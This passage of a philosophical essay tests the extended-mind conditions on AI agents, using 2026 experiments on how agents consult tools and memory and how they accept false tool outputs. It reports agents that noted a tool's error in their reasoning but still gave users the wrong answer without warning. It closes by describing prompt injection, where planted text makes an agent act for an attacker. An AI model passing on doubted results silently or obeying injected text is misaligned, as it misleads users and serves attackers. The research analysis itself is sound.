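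Sprevak's argument can also be made using only beliefs. Rupert notes that people often fail to consider stored beliefs that bear on what they are doing, so constancy is too demanding even for ordinary memory. Suppose Inga learned a neighbor's address as a child and has not thought about it for forty years. She still believes it. The natural defense is that constancy applies to the resource as a whole, and Inga uses her memory all day, even if she never uses that part of it. But the phone user can say the same about her search engine, and Otto can say it about directory assistance. If constancy applies to each entry instead, most entries in the directory fail the condition, and so does the neighbor's address. Past endorsement would distinguish the address from the directory entries, since Inga once accepted the address, but it again raises the problem of beliefs that nobody ever consciously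 accepted.

Wheeler attacks the argument earlier, at the fourth step. As Drayson reports, he thinks Sprevak needs a stronger claim about Martians than functionalists usually make. They say that a physically different creature could have mental states like ours. They are surely right not to claim that everything going on inside its head would be mental, since the blood vessels in a human head aren't mental. An unused program that the Martian knows nothing about is a poor candidate for part of its mind. If we don't count the program as mental in the Martian's head, parity gives us no reason to count the copy on the desktop.

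*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers another reply. The conditions for being a psychological state of any sort may be fairly general, while the conditions for being a human belief may include relations to human consciousness and deliberate judgment. Martians could have minds because their states are connected to one another in their own way. The entries in a human notebook may lack the connections that human beliefs have, and they have no connections to Martian states. A functionalist can therefore accept that Martians have minds without counting libraries as part of human minds. But the same reasoning may exclude Otto's notebook, so the reply is a better defense of functionalism than of the extended mind.

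### Clear cases and hard ones

Wadham points out that Sprevak tacitly treats each condition as necessary for belief, a reading Chalmers rejected in his reply to Aizawa. But even if a belief can fail any one of the conditions, it may not be able to fail them all. A restaurant can do without waiters, or menus, or tables, but an empty room is not a restaurant. Sprevak's inner examples each fail at least one condition, whereas the calendar program fails nearly all of them.

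The next table treats the conditions as signs and applies them to each resource as a whole. The ratings follow from the original stories, except those for the trusting phone user, whose habits are stipulated.

| Resource | Constancy | Accessibility | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Directory assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
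| Search engine, trusting user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Search engine, cautious user | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Map that somebody uses once | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| Calendar program that nobody has run | No | Partly | No occasion yet | No |

The notebook clearly meets the conditions better than the map and the calendar program do. This is a modest achievement for the conditions, because it lets someone who finds Otto's case persuasive accept it without also accepting everything on her computer as part of her mind. The conditions help much less with directory assistance and the trusted search engine, which differ from the notebook only in past endorsement. These fall well short of Otto's case if past endorsement counts for a lot, but if it counts for nothing, they meet the conditions as well as the notebook does, and the objection about strangers' phone numbers stands.

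So the list works as a graded guide to clear cases, but it does not draw a boundary. Even the guide depends on how people behave at a given time. The two search-engine rows can describe the same woman with the same phone. On Clark's three conditions, the search engine could be outside her mind one year and part of it the next, just because she stopped checking the results.

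## Are tools and memory stores constant and accessible to an agent in the required sense?

The phone user had her search engine within reach all day and used it often, so only her trust in it was in doubt. An agent can reach many of its tools even faster, but it may ignore a tool on its list. Several experiments from 2026 measured how agents use their tools, files and memory stores. The results mostly support the premise that lookups take little effort, but they give much less support to constancy.

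### How fast a store has to be

Khan and Lipizzi read constancy and accessibility as a latency budget, a limit on the time that memory may add to each reasoning step. Their formula for affordable lookups follows from that limit. If a step has r seconds of reasoning and f lookups of c seconds each, it lasts r + fc seconds, and memory may take up at most a share β of it:

fc ≤ β(r + fc)

fc(1 − β) ≤ βr

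f ≤ β / (1 − β) × r / c

With β at 10 percent, the first fraction is one ninth, so a one-second reasoning step leaves about 111 milliseconds for memory. The number of lookups that fit in that time depends on c, which is the time to convert the query into numerical form plus the time to search the store.

| Where the work happens | Time per lookup (c) | Affordable lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and search inside the agent's program | 0.1166 ms | 953 |
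| Remote conversion, search inside the program | 202 ms | 0.55 |
| Remote conversion, cloud database | 312 ms | 0.36 |

The fast store loses nearly all its advantage if a remote service has to convert the query first. The results also depend on the model's speed. If each step took ten seconds instead of one, the formula would allow three lookups per step even in the cloud database. Switching to a slower model could therefore turn the same database from an outside service into working memory, which Khan and Lipizzi accept. They also apply the formula to people. For a person who takes about a second over a deliberate act and 50 to 200 milliseconds to retrieve something, it allows between 0.6 and 2 retrievals per act, which they think fits the limits of human working memory.

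Setting β at 10 percent is debatable. A different value would leave the stores in the same order, but it could change which of them allow at least one lookup per step. All three arrangements are faster than Otto's notebook regardless of β.

For information to be accessible, an agent must be able to find the right page as well as open it quickly. Mainen tested this in *The Library Theorem* by asking GPT-4o-mini to look up one entry among 500 random ones, stored ten to a page. The agent typically read one page when it had a table of contents and 21 when it didn't. With 2,000 entries, a search used about 914,000 tokens without a table of contents and 6,000 with one. The newer GPT-5.4 did better when the pages were in order, finding an entry among 500 in about five reads. So an agent may be able to quickly open any page in a large, disorganized store and still struggle to find information in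 it. Most databases and search engines have indexes, but an agent's own notes may not.

### When a slow store goes unused

Khan and Lipizzi also ran an experiment that varied only the store's speed. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted through 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier alerts in different words. The models could see only the last four exchanges, so they lost track of alerts they had already handled. Before each investigation, the loop guard checked the store for an earlier match and blocked any repeat. The guard could spend 100 milliseconds on lookups in each turn of six alerts. When the remaining time was too short for another lookup, investigations went ahead unchecked.

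With no added delay, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. They averaged about 1.5 repeats with a delay of 15 milliseconds per lookup, about 4 with 30 milliseconds, and 6.2 with 50 milliseconds. At 110 milliseconds, a typical round trip to a cloud database, no lookup finished within the time limit, and the agents repeated 7.2 of the 12 on average. Khan develops the store the agents used, but every version of the guard ran on that same store, and the delays were artificial.

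The store's answers were correct at every speed. Delay did harm only because the guard consulted the store less often, so in this experiment a loss of accessibility caused a loss of constancy. But that connection depended on the time limit. Without one, the guard could have waited for every answer, as Otto does while he turns the pages of his notebook.

The agents also repeated few investigations without constant lookups, when software copied the store's contents into the context window at the start of each turn and made no further checks. They averaged about 0.5 repeats, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fast guard. Similarly, someone with a better memory than Otto's could read her notebook every morning and leave it at home. She might get through the day just as well, but the notebook would not be a constant in her life in Clark and Chalmers's sense.

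### Stores that agents seldom read

Software consulted the memory store in the alert experiment, but in Khan and Lipizzi's other main experiment the model chose whether to consult it. A user planning a trip mentioned five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. By then the requirements were no longer in the agent's four-message window. Without a memory store, four models from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5 recalled none of them in any run. With tools for saving and retrieving notes, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five on average.

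The store kept everything these agents saved. They saved up to 17 items but searched only once, for at most eight items. They saved the same requirement up to four times because they could no longer see that they had saved it, and the duplicates pushed some requirements out of the search results. Every requirement that the search returned also appeared in the agent's answer, which supports attributing the failure to a lack of constancy rather than a lack of endorsement.

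In a longer version with 25 turns and a filter against duplicates, the agents again consulted the store only once per run, at the final question. That is a consultation rate of 100 percent if only the final question counts as a relevant occasion, but about 9 percent (1 in 11) if the saved requirements would also have helped with, say, ten earlier replies. Khan and Lipizzi didn't classify the earlier turns by whether the saved requirements would have helped. Their prompt also told the agents to search when the user asked for earlier information, so a different prompt might have led to more reading. Even so, in a later rerun, GPT-5-nano sometimes saved facts and never searched for them.

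Mainen requires the agent to consult the store, but one of his experiments shows that an agent can also fail to do so because the model already has an answer. GPT-4o-mini had to use a two-level index to find first the section and then the page for each entry. When the entries were plain numbers, it read one page and answered correctly every time. When they were encyclopedia facts, which it had probably seen in training, its accuracy was 90 percent with 100 entries but only 27 percent with 200. In most trials with 200 entries, the agent never opened a page of data and kept generating plausible answers until it had used up its 100,000 tokens.

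Mainen blames the familiar content, but this explanation is incomplete, because the same model answered every question about the same 200 encyclopedia entries correctly when it used a simpler one-level index. Familiarity seems to have caused trouble mainly when the lookup took more steps. Mainen did not repeat the encyclopedia test with GPT-5.4, so newer models may be less prone to this problem.

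An agent can reasonably skip a lookup when it already knows the answer. Inga doesn't need a notebook to find the museum, because she remembers the address. Similarly, a model that learned a fact in training may not need a database entry containing it. Better-trained models could therefore have less reason to consult many of their resources. Constancy is in doubt when an agent doesn't look something up even though it needs the stored information or has no good reason to trust its own answer.

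### Reports that agents leave unopened

Many harnesses now save a long tool result to a file and give the model a short preview or a pointer to the file, instead of pasting the result into the context window. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects agents that use PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, such as how acidic a solution would be after a reaction. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the context window, shortening it if necessary. In another, the agent received a table of contents and could open the parts it wanted.

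The agents often did not open the saved report. After the researchers added an instruction naming it as the authoritative source, the agents read at least part of it in nearly every run.

| Model | Runs in which the agent read any of the saved report | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | Not tested |

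In most of the runs where they skipped the report, the GPT models read a second file they had asked the simulator to write, which usually contained the same values with more digits. On one question, GPT-5.1 found an acidity of 2.75065 in this file, cut it to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. The unopened report gave the correct figure, 2.751. To isolate the effect of saving the report, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after it had run a simulation, then continued from the same point both with the report given to it and with the report saved for it to open. Its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower when it had to open the report itself.

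The report was relevant to every question, so these figures can serve as consultation rates. The example thresholds for the shop's delivery agent were 50 percent for the lenient test and 90 percent for the strict one. By those thresholds, the saved report passes the lenient test for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fails it for the other two models. It doesn't pass the strict test for any model without the added instruction. The simulator as a whole does better, because the agents' own files also came from it. The result depends on what we count as one resource, as it does with web search and individual web pages.

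The experiment also strengthens the "Otto 2-step" objection. Clark could dismiss the extra step of looking up the address as explaining nothing about Otto, but that step does help explain how these agents behaved. The table of contents showed them where the answer was, yet in many runs they never opened the report. An agent that has only a pointer to a file is therefore in a weaker position than Otto, unless it also reliably follows such pointers.

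Harnesses can load tools on demand in a similar way. Codex lists every tool in every prompt, but a long list takes up space in the context window. A harness could instead provide one tool for finding others, and describe a weather service only after the model searches for it. Premise 1, that a connected tool is available at every step, would then be true of the finder but only indirectly true of the weather service. An agent that doesn't know the service exists may never search for it, even if a call would take half a second. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues varied how the harness delivered results, not how it listed tools, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how often agents would miss a tool this way.

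### What leads an agent to call a tool

A model's decision to call a tool can depend on a single word. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues studied seven open models with 4 to 24 billion weights, using programming tasks selected because changing the verb changed the model's behavior. The model started a tool call when asked to "write" a piece of code, but replied directly when asked to "discuss" it in an otherwise identical prompt.

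In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the researchers measured the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of request. When they added this difference at one point in the network, the model started a tool call for every test request it would otherwise have answered directly. Subtracting it prevented every call the model would otherwise have made. The effect was weaker in long customer-support conversations with at least 16 tools, where subtracting the difference prevented 37 percent of calls and adding it produced calls on 70 percent of the turns that would otherwise have begun with ordinary text.

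The probability of a tool call also depended on the prompt's formatting. For a neutrally worded task, it was 0.85 with the full prompt and almost zero without the template that shows the model how to write a call. When the prompt included the template but no tool descriptions or other instructions, the probability was almost one, whether the user wanted the code written or discussed.

A model that skips the tool when a user only wants to discuss code may be behaving sensibly. But the effect of the template is harder to reconcile with constancy, because a template for writing calls doesn't show whether a particular task needs one. Otto opens his notebook because he needs something in it, whereas these small models were also responding to how a developer had laid out the prompt. Clark and Chalmers allow constancy to depend on present dispositions, so a disposition of this kind could still count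 if it led the agent to the right resource on most relevant occasions, but Gong and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Frequent tool calls can be misleading too. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could break so that each search returned a paragraph belonging to some other question. The researchers recorded the agents' opinions of these paragraphs, mostly by asking in a separate copy of the conversation, and the agents called the results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered on at most 7 percent of questions.

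Stopping to answer would often have been better. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right from what it already knew or had worked out. Another test compared agents at the same step after different histories. An agent that took account of its own judgments should stop more often after an unbroken run of useless results than after a mix of useful and useless ones. Without prompting, the four open models tested this way stopped more often after the mix. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of the seven agents whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting.

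Counting calls alone would therefore overstate how constant the broken search tool was, since it returned almost nothing relevant. The agents also kept using a source whose results they rejected, so even very frequent use doesn't imply endorsement.

### Surroundings as memory

The best evidence on the other side comes from much simpler agents that have no tools. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, or learning through rewards, to train agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each agent could see only a small area around its square. A path to the goal was visible on the grid in some runs but not in others.

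The researchers say that an agent externalizes memory if agents of the same design, with no more internal capacity, do worse without the helpful features of the environment. They measure capacity by the number of adjustable weights. A simple agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than one with 64 weights per action did without a path. Without a path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, so they learned to use the path without any separate incentive.

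A mathematical result supports the comparison with memory. Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came before it. In their example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows that she has previously seen the page unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about what the agent will observe next. The artifact makes the earlier observation redundant, so the agent has less to remember.

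These agents see the path whenever they are near it, without having to decide to consult it, so the way their senses work makes it constant and accessible. In a language agent, the equivalent is text that the harness puts into the context window at every step. Khan and Lipizzi tried something similar when they told agents to end every reply with a list of the user's requirements so far. These agents recalled all five requirements in all 20 short runs, better than the agents with a memory store had done before the duplicate filter was added. The agents that kept a list didn't have to remember to search, but they had to rewrite the list in every reply.

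However, the visible path is not a close match for Otto's notebook, because the researchers drew it in advance and it gave the agent information about places it had never visited. It was more like Haugeland's interstate, which can guide a driver who has never traveled it. In the experiment closest to Otto's case, the agent left its own trail as it moved, and the trail gradually faded. The researchers found statistically significant evidence of external memory in that experiment at only one of the five agent sizes. Rupert could accept all of these results, since under his hypothesis of embedded cognition, too, agents may need less inside their heads when they have outside help.

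### What remains of the triviality claim

For these two conditions, the claim about architecture holds only for information that reaches the model at every step without a request, such as the text in the context window or, for the agents on the grid, whatever is in view. It does not hold for a tool, file or memory store that the model must choose to consult, and those were the resources that seemed to make the conditions trivial to satisfy.

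The claim about configuration is much better supported. One instruction raised GPT-5.2's use of the saved report from about 40 percent of runs to all of them, and a harness can guarantee a lookup by doing it automatically, though such a lookup may not count as the agent's own. Instructions alone don't always work. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues told agents to stop searching after five useless results, the agents followed the rule at most partly, and they reliably stopped in line with their own judgments only when the harness left them no other action. A developer also can't make a slow resource fast by changing the prompt. Still, for most fast digital resources, a developer who controls the harness can probably make the agent meet both conditions.

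In practice, agents meet the accessibility condition much more easily than the constancy condition. Most digital tools are accessible by the standard of Otto's notebook, apart from very slow services and large stores without an index. Constancy varies with the model, the wording of the prompt and the way the harness delivers results. None of these experiments measured consultation rates for all the tools in a commercial agent, so they can't establish how often agents in general meet the constancy condition. But the triviality argument requires nearly every resource to meet it almost fully, and although GPT-5.2 received the simulator's report in every run when the harness pasted it in, it opened the same report in only 40 percent of runs when the harness saved it to a file.

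## Do agents accept what their tools return without checking it?

The chemistry simulator's reports were reliable, so an agent lost nothing by believing the ones it opened. Automatic endorsement is easier to measure when a tool is wrong. If a result's arrival in the context window made agents endorse it automatically, as premise 3 of the triviality argument assumes, they would adopt nearly every error that reached them. Several 2026 experiments gave agents tools that returned wrong answers but no planted instructions.

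### Errors in three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned:

- Web search: the agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, for example by naming Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- Sub-agent: the agents had to summarize documents and could delegate the reading to a second language model. It returned a short summary of each document with one central claim replaced by a false one.
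- Code executor: the agents wrote programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent's final answer included the false content. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

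| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Lowest and highest model | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

Adopting a tool's error can be reasonable, since people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. The override rate is more worrying. All 14 models could say without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

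Still, these rates count against premise 3 if it means that agents automatically endorse what their tools return. All the errors reached the context window, yet the agents left about a third of them out of their answers in web search and more than half with the other two tools. An omission wasn't necessarily a rejection, because an agent could drop a false claim from its summary to save space. But the agents also discriminated between errors, since adoption fell from 68.0 to 12.6 percent when the search results gave an answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Otto would presumably also hesitate if his notebook gave an impossible location for the museum, so accepting information without scrutiny can't mean accepting every claim, however implausible.

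Agents were more likely to adopt an error when they had less knowledge of their own to check it against. They adopted 24.0 percent of the false claims about well-known papers that the models could have seen in training, and 55.4 percent of those about papers published too late to be in the training data. In arithmetic, they adopted 13.0 percent of the errors in addition and 57.1 percent of those in logarithms. They adopted 56.3 percent of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign, but 14.7 percent of those with the sign reversed. Differences between the tools may therefore partly reflect how plausible the planted errors were.

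The highest rate came from a test in which seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents and could learn their contents only from a sub-agent's report. When the report supported a wrong option, the models chose it 94.7 percent of the time. Otto is in a similar position because he has no memory of the museum's address to compare with the notebook. He might hesitate more if he did.

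### Doubt followed by adoption

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that six of the models generated before adopting an error. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering left the fullest record. In runs where the larger version adopted an error from the code executor, its reasoning mentioned a problem with the result 96.0 percent of the time and stated the correct answer 64.2 percent of the time. The figures for the smaller version were 87.9 and 73.0 percent. Both still gave the user the wrong number in these runs. The larger version warned the user in 6.9 percent of them, and the smaller version never did. Across all 14 models, 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted an error from the search tool or the executor included a warning.

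The researchers counted complaints about formatting and rounding as well as doubts about the number itself. For the GPT and Gemini models, they had only summaries of the reasoning, and many runs lacked even those. The GPT summaries mentioned a problem in 4 to 15 percent of cases, but it isn't clear whether the full reasoning contained fewer doubts or the summaries left them out.

Suppose Otto reads "53rd Street" in his notebook, remarks that he seems to remember 51st, and walks to 53rd anyway. He has accepted the entry, because he acts on it, but not without scrutiny. Chalmers takes endorsing the entry to mean having the belief actively in mind, and it is hard to say which address Otto believes. It is even harder to say what an agent believes when it writes down the right answer and reports the wrong one.

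Automatic endorsement is much rarer if it excludes cases where the model expressed any doubt. The larger Qwen3 model adopted the executor's errors in 173 of 900 runs, but its reasoning mentioned a problem in all but 7 of those, so it adopted errors without question in less than 1 percent of runs. In web search, the same calculation lowers the model's rate from 57.7 percent to about 24 percent.

However, doubt that never affects the answer is hardly scrutiny. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more after its first search. They conclude that an agent can sound doubtful while following misleading evidence. Clark and Chalmers identify beliefs largely by their effect on what a person does, which gives them reason to discount doubts that don't affect behavior.

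We can't tell from Yang and colleagues' figures whether the doubts made a difference, because the figures cover only runs that ended in adoption. The larger Qwen3 model avoided the executor's error in about 81 percent of its runs, and doubt may have been the reason. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often doubt came before agents rejected an error with how often it came before they adopted one. Until then, adoption rates are best read as an upper limit on how often these agents automatically endorsed the errors.

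Obedience is another possible explanation. The prompt for the arithmetic problems included an instruction to use the executor, so an agent might report the executor's number without treating it as true. In a related test, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same wrong numbers as information from the user. The models adopted them 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent when the numbers came from the tool. This resembles Clark's contrast between Otto's notebook and other people's opinions, which we usually scrutinize. But the two set-ups also differed in whether the agent had a tool, and web search showed no such drop (75.4 percent through the tool and 77.4 percent from the user).

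Agents also sometimes fail to act on true results. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse or query. In some pairs, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. For example, a file's own record might date a document to 2024 while a registry listed the 2025 version. When agents failed to stop on such tasks, they had already received the relevant result 74 percent of the time. Models did worst on conflicting evidence, one of eight categories, where they handled both tasks in a pair correctly only 28 percent of the time. An agent can't consistently accept the results of two tools that disagree, so the more tools it has, the less likely it is to be able to endorse them all automatically.

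### When wrong results keep coming

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a bad tool is worse than none. They kept the agent's prompt, possible actions and settings the same and varied only whether its tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. For the two search tasks, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from pages other than the one the agent had asked for. For the calculator, it was results that were off by roughly 10 percent. Scores for the multi-step questions measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of the agent's answer match the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

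| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking factual claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent did much worse with misleading evidence than with none. When the wrong paragraphs were made more plausible by taking them only from pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the multi-step questions rose only to 9.5. But when only the first search was misleading and later ones returned correct evidence, it scored 39.1, nearly as well as with a reliable tool.

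These scores measure how much damage the wrong results did, not how often the agents believed them. When the search results were misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it was floundering, and an agent that keeps searching has probably not accepted what it has found. This is uptake without acceptance, as with the agents that called their search results useless and kept searching. The calculator is better evidence of acceptance, because an agent that relied on its slightly wrong results would get most answers wrong. Even for the calculator, though, the researchers report accuracy but not how many wrong answers used its numbers.

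### Checks that repeat the error

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) counts the errors that agents adopted without checking, which is the most relevant measurement of automatic endorsement. The agents answered questions about small tables of data, such as which store had the highest revenue. Software between the tool and the agent altered the tool's result, for example by attaching the correct amount to the wrong store. The software left the table intact, so an agent could find the mistake by looking at the table again.

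Tao and Yin call a run "blind compliance" when the agent adopted the error without noticing a problem or gathering fresh evidence, although the altered results contained no instructions. In LangGraph, one of the harnesses they used, GPT-5.4-mini did this in 79 percent of the runs in which it received a wrong result on a numerical task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 26 percent. When the error concerned labels or the meaning of columns, the rates were 21 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In smolagents, another harness, GPT-5.4-mini's rates were 52 percent for numerical tasks and 60 percent for label or column tasks. There were only 34 numerical tasks and 24 label or column tasks, so small differences could be due to chance, but the same model's tendency to check clearly varied with the harness and the kind of error.

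Agents that check may still end up with the wrong answer. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which the software could corrupt later results as well as the first. In 101 of them, the agent gathered fresh evidence and then adopted a wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check also returned corrupted evidence. Each of the other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the automatic scoring found the correct answer in only one of the 23. So in most of the 101 trials, the agent never received the evidence it needed.

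A smaller experiment with public data confirms that the agents' success depends heavily on the evidence they receive. The agents started with wrong results, then either reviewed their earlier work or began again. With correct evidence, they succeeded in 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 fresh attempts. When the tool corrupted every relevant value again, they failed every time.

The errors from Yang and colleagues' code executor were also persistent, because it altered its output by the same factor each time. Nearly every model called the executor more often when it returned wrong numbers, which suggests that the agents noticed something. But rerunning the same calculation would have repeated the mistake and might have looked like confirmation. An agent could have exposed the fault by asking the program to print the number 1. If Otto read a wrong entry in his notebook twice, he would likewise be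 scrutinizing it in a way that couldn't reveal the error, and he would still go to the wrong street.

### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026) argue in *When the Tool Decides* that more capable agents are not more skeptical of their tools. They asked agents to assign scientific papers to one of 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a model trained on which papers cite each other. The network often made mistakes without the researchers planting any. It correctly classified 30 percent of the papers whose citation links were mostly to papers on other subjects, and 71 percent of those linked mostly to papers on their own subject.

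With the tool, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, gave the same answer as the network 97.6 to 99.2 percent of the time. Those answers matched the ones it gave without the tool only 17 to 37 percent of the time. The tool also offered a score for flagging papers on which the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83 percent of cases the agent made a single call and read only the predicted subject.

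Agreement with the network averaged 60 percent for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, 97 percent for the one with 3 billion and 98 percent for the one with 7 billion. The smallest model was less accurate than the network, so its disagreement looks more like a lack of ability than skepticism.

Deferring was also sensible for the largest of the three, because without tools it classified only 16 to 42 percent of the papers correctly, which was worse than the network in every group. Wang and Vemuri point out that a tool for looking up the subjects of neighboring papers did better than the network in one group, with 81 percent correct against 71. But they gave that tool to a separate version of the agent, so the agent with the network couldn't have switched to it. They also tried several rules for deciding when to distrust the network, and estimate that rules using the available information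 could recover at most about a third of the accuracy lost by always deferring.

Yang and colleagues tested much larger models and found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5 percent of the sub-agent's errors, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4 percent. The two were almost equal with the code executor, and GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more of the executor's errors than GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning before answering reduced adoption more consistently. With reasoning, the larger Qwen3 model's adoption of plausible errors fell from 75.7 to 57.7 percent in web search and from 37.9 to 19.2 percent with the executor.

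In a smaller test with 90 search questions, Grok 4.6 adopted 48.9 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2 percent, GPT-5.4 52.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 59.3 percent. These rates are below the average for the main 14 models but far from zero. The studies don't support the claim that stronger models always defer more. Very small models may lack the competence to use a tool's answer at all. Among models that can use one, stronger models seem to adopt somewhat fewer errors, though not consistently.

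### What reduced adoption

Yang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the prompt for six models. The rates in the table are for adoption of plausible errors.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
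| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare results with prior knowledge also made the agents doubt correct results, lowering their accuracy from 94.2 to 90.9 percent when the search tool was working properly. The instruction to verify did not cause this drop, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

Labels on the search results had less effect. Adoption was 70.3 percent for results labeled as low in reliability and 74.9 percent for those labeled as high, although the agents had instructions to consider the labels. Labels that named a source lowered adoption slightly, from 75.4 percent without a label to between 71.1 and 72.4 percent, with little difference between sources such as Reuters (72.2 percent) and Reddit (72.0 percent).

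Further training did not work much better. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same wrong result to prefer the one that resists the error, reduced adoption of wrong results by 4.7 percentage points in one model and by less than 1.5 points in two others. Training on examples of successful searches with correct results raised adoption by 12.1 points in GPT-OSS-20B.

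A simple classifier could use three models' internal activity to distinguish correct from corrupted executor results almost perfectly, even when the model accepted both. Shifting that activity in the direction associated with corrupted results generally lowered adoption, but the strongest shift also made the models less accurate when the tool was right. The classifier shows that the models' activity differed between correct and corrupted results, but not that they treated the corrupted ones as errors.

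Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that repeated each search and rejected inconsistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the wrong results, but the agent's performance improved only a little because the model often had no good answer of its own to use instead. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made performance worse. A second attempt helped more in Tao and Yin's main test, where the software corrupted only the first result. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 89 to 100 percent when the harness ran the task again and used the second answer. When the harness asked the second run to verify the first answer, the success rate was only 90 percent.

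When developers leave the decision to the model, they seem to have less control over what it accepts than over what it consults. This matters for the claim that they can configure an agent to meet the conditions for any resource they choose. One added instruction made GPT-5.2 consult the simulator's report in every run, but the instructions about trust changed average adoption by at most 10 percentage points. Developers can bypass the model by having the harness act on a result directly.

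### From planted errors to ordinary results

Most of these studies planted errors, but the trust condition concerns everything a resource returns. Most of what a working tool returns is true, and agents have less reason to reject true results than errors. They should therefore accept ordinary results more often than they accept errors.

The web search tests give a rough estimate of how often agents use what a tool returns. Without tools, the six models that received the added instructions answered an average of about 53 percent of the questions correctly. With correct search results and no added instruction, they answered 94.2 percent correctly. Even if they kept every answer they already had right, they must have used the search results for nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions. Wang and Vemuri's agents, whose tool made only natural errors, agreed with it about 98 percent of the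 time. Neither figure measures how often the agents checked the tool's output before accepting it.

If we apply the delivery agent's lenient threshold of 70 percent to planted errors, web search passes for 7 of the 14 models, while the sub-agent and the code executor fail for all 14. Most working tools would probably pass on ordinary results. The acceptance condition therefore excludes few resources when tools work, and distinguishes between them more clearly when they return errors.

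Which measurement to use depends on what "without scrutiny" means. If it describes what usually happens, ordinary results are the right test, and agents come close to meeting the condition for many of their tools. If it describes a disposition, errors are a better test, because an agent with no scrutiny would adopt false results as often as true ones. The disposition reading better fits Clark's comparison with a clear memory, since we sometimes trust a memory even when it is wrong. On that reading, the agents fall well short of automatic endorsement for the code executor but come much closer for web search. We might expect the reverse from Clark's human case, in which Google was the resource that failed on trust.

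## What does prompt injection do to the condition of automatic endorsement?

The altered search results and calculations in those experiments were false, but they contained no instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker adds text to material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email, a comment in a program or a product review. The text is worded so that the agent will take it as an instruction. If this works, the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Developers therefore try to make agents less trusting, and an agent that trusts its tools less may no longer meet the condition of automatic endorsement.

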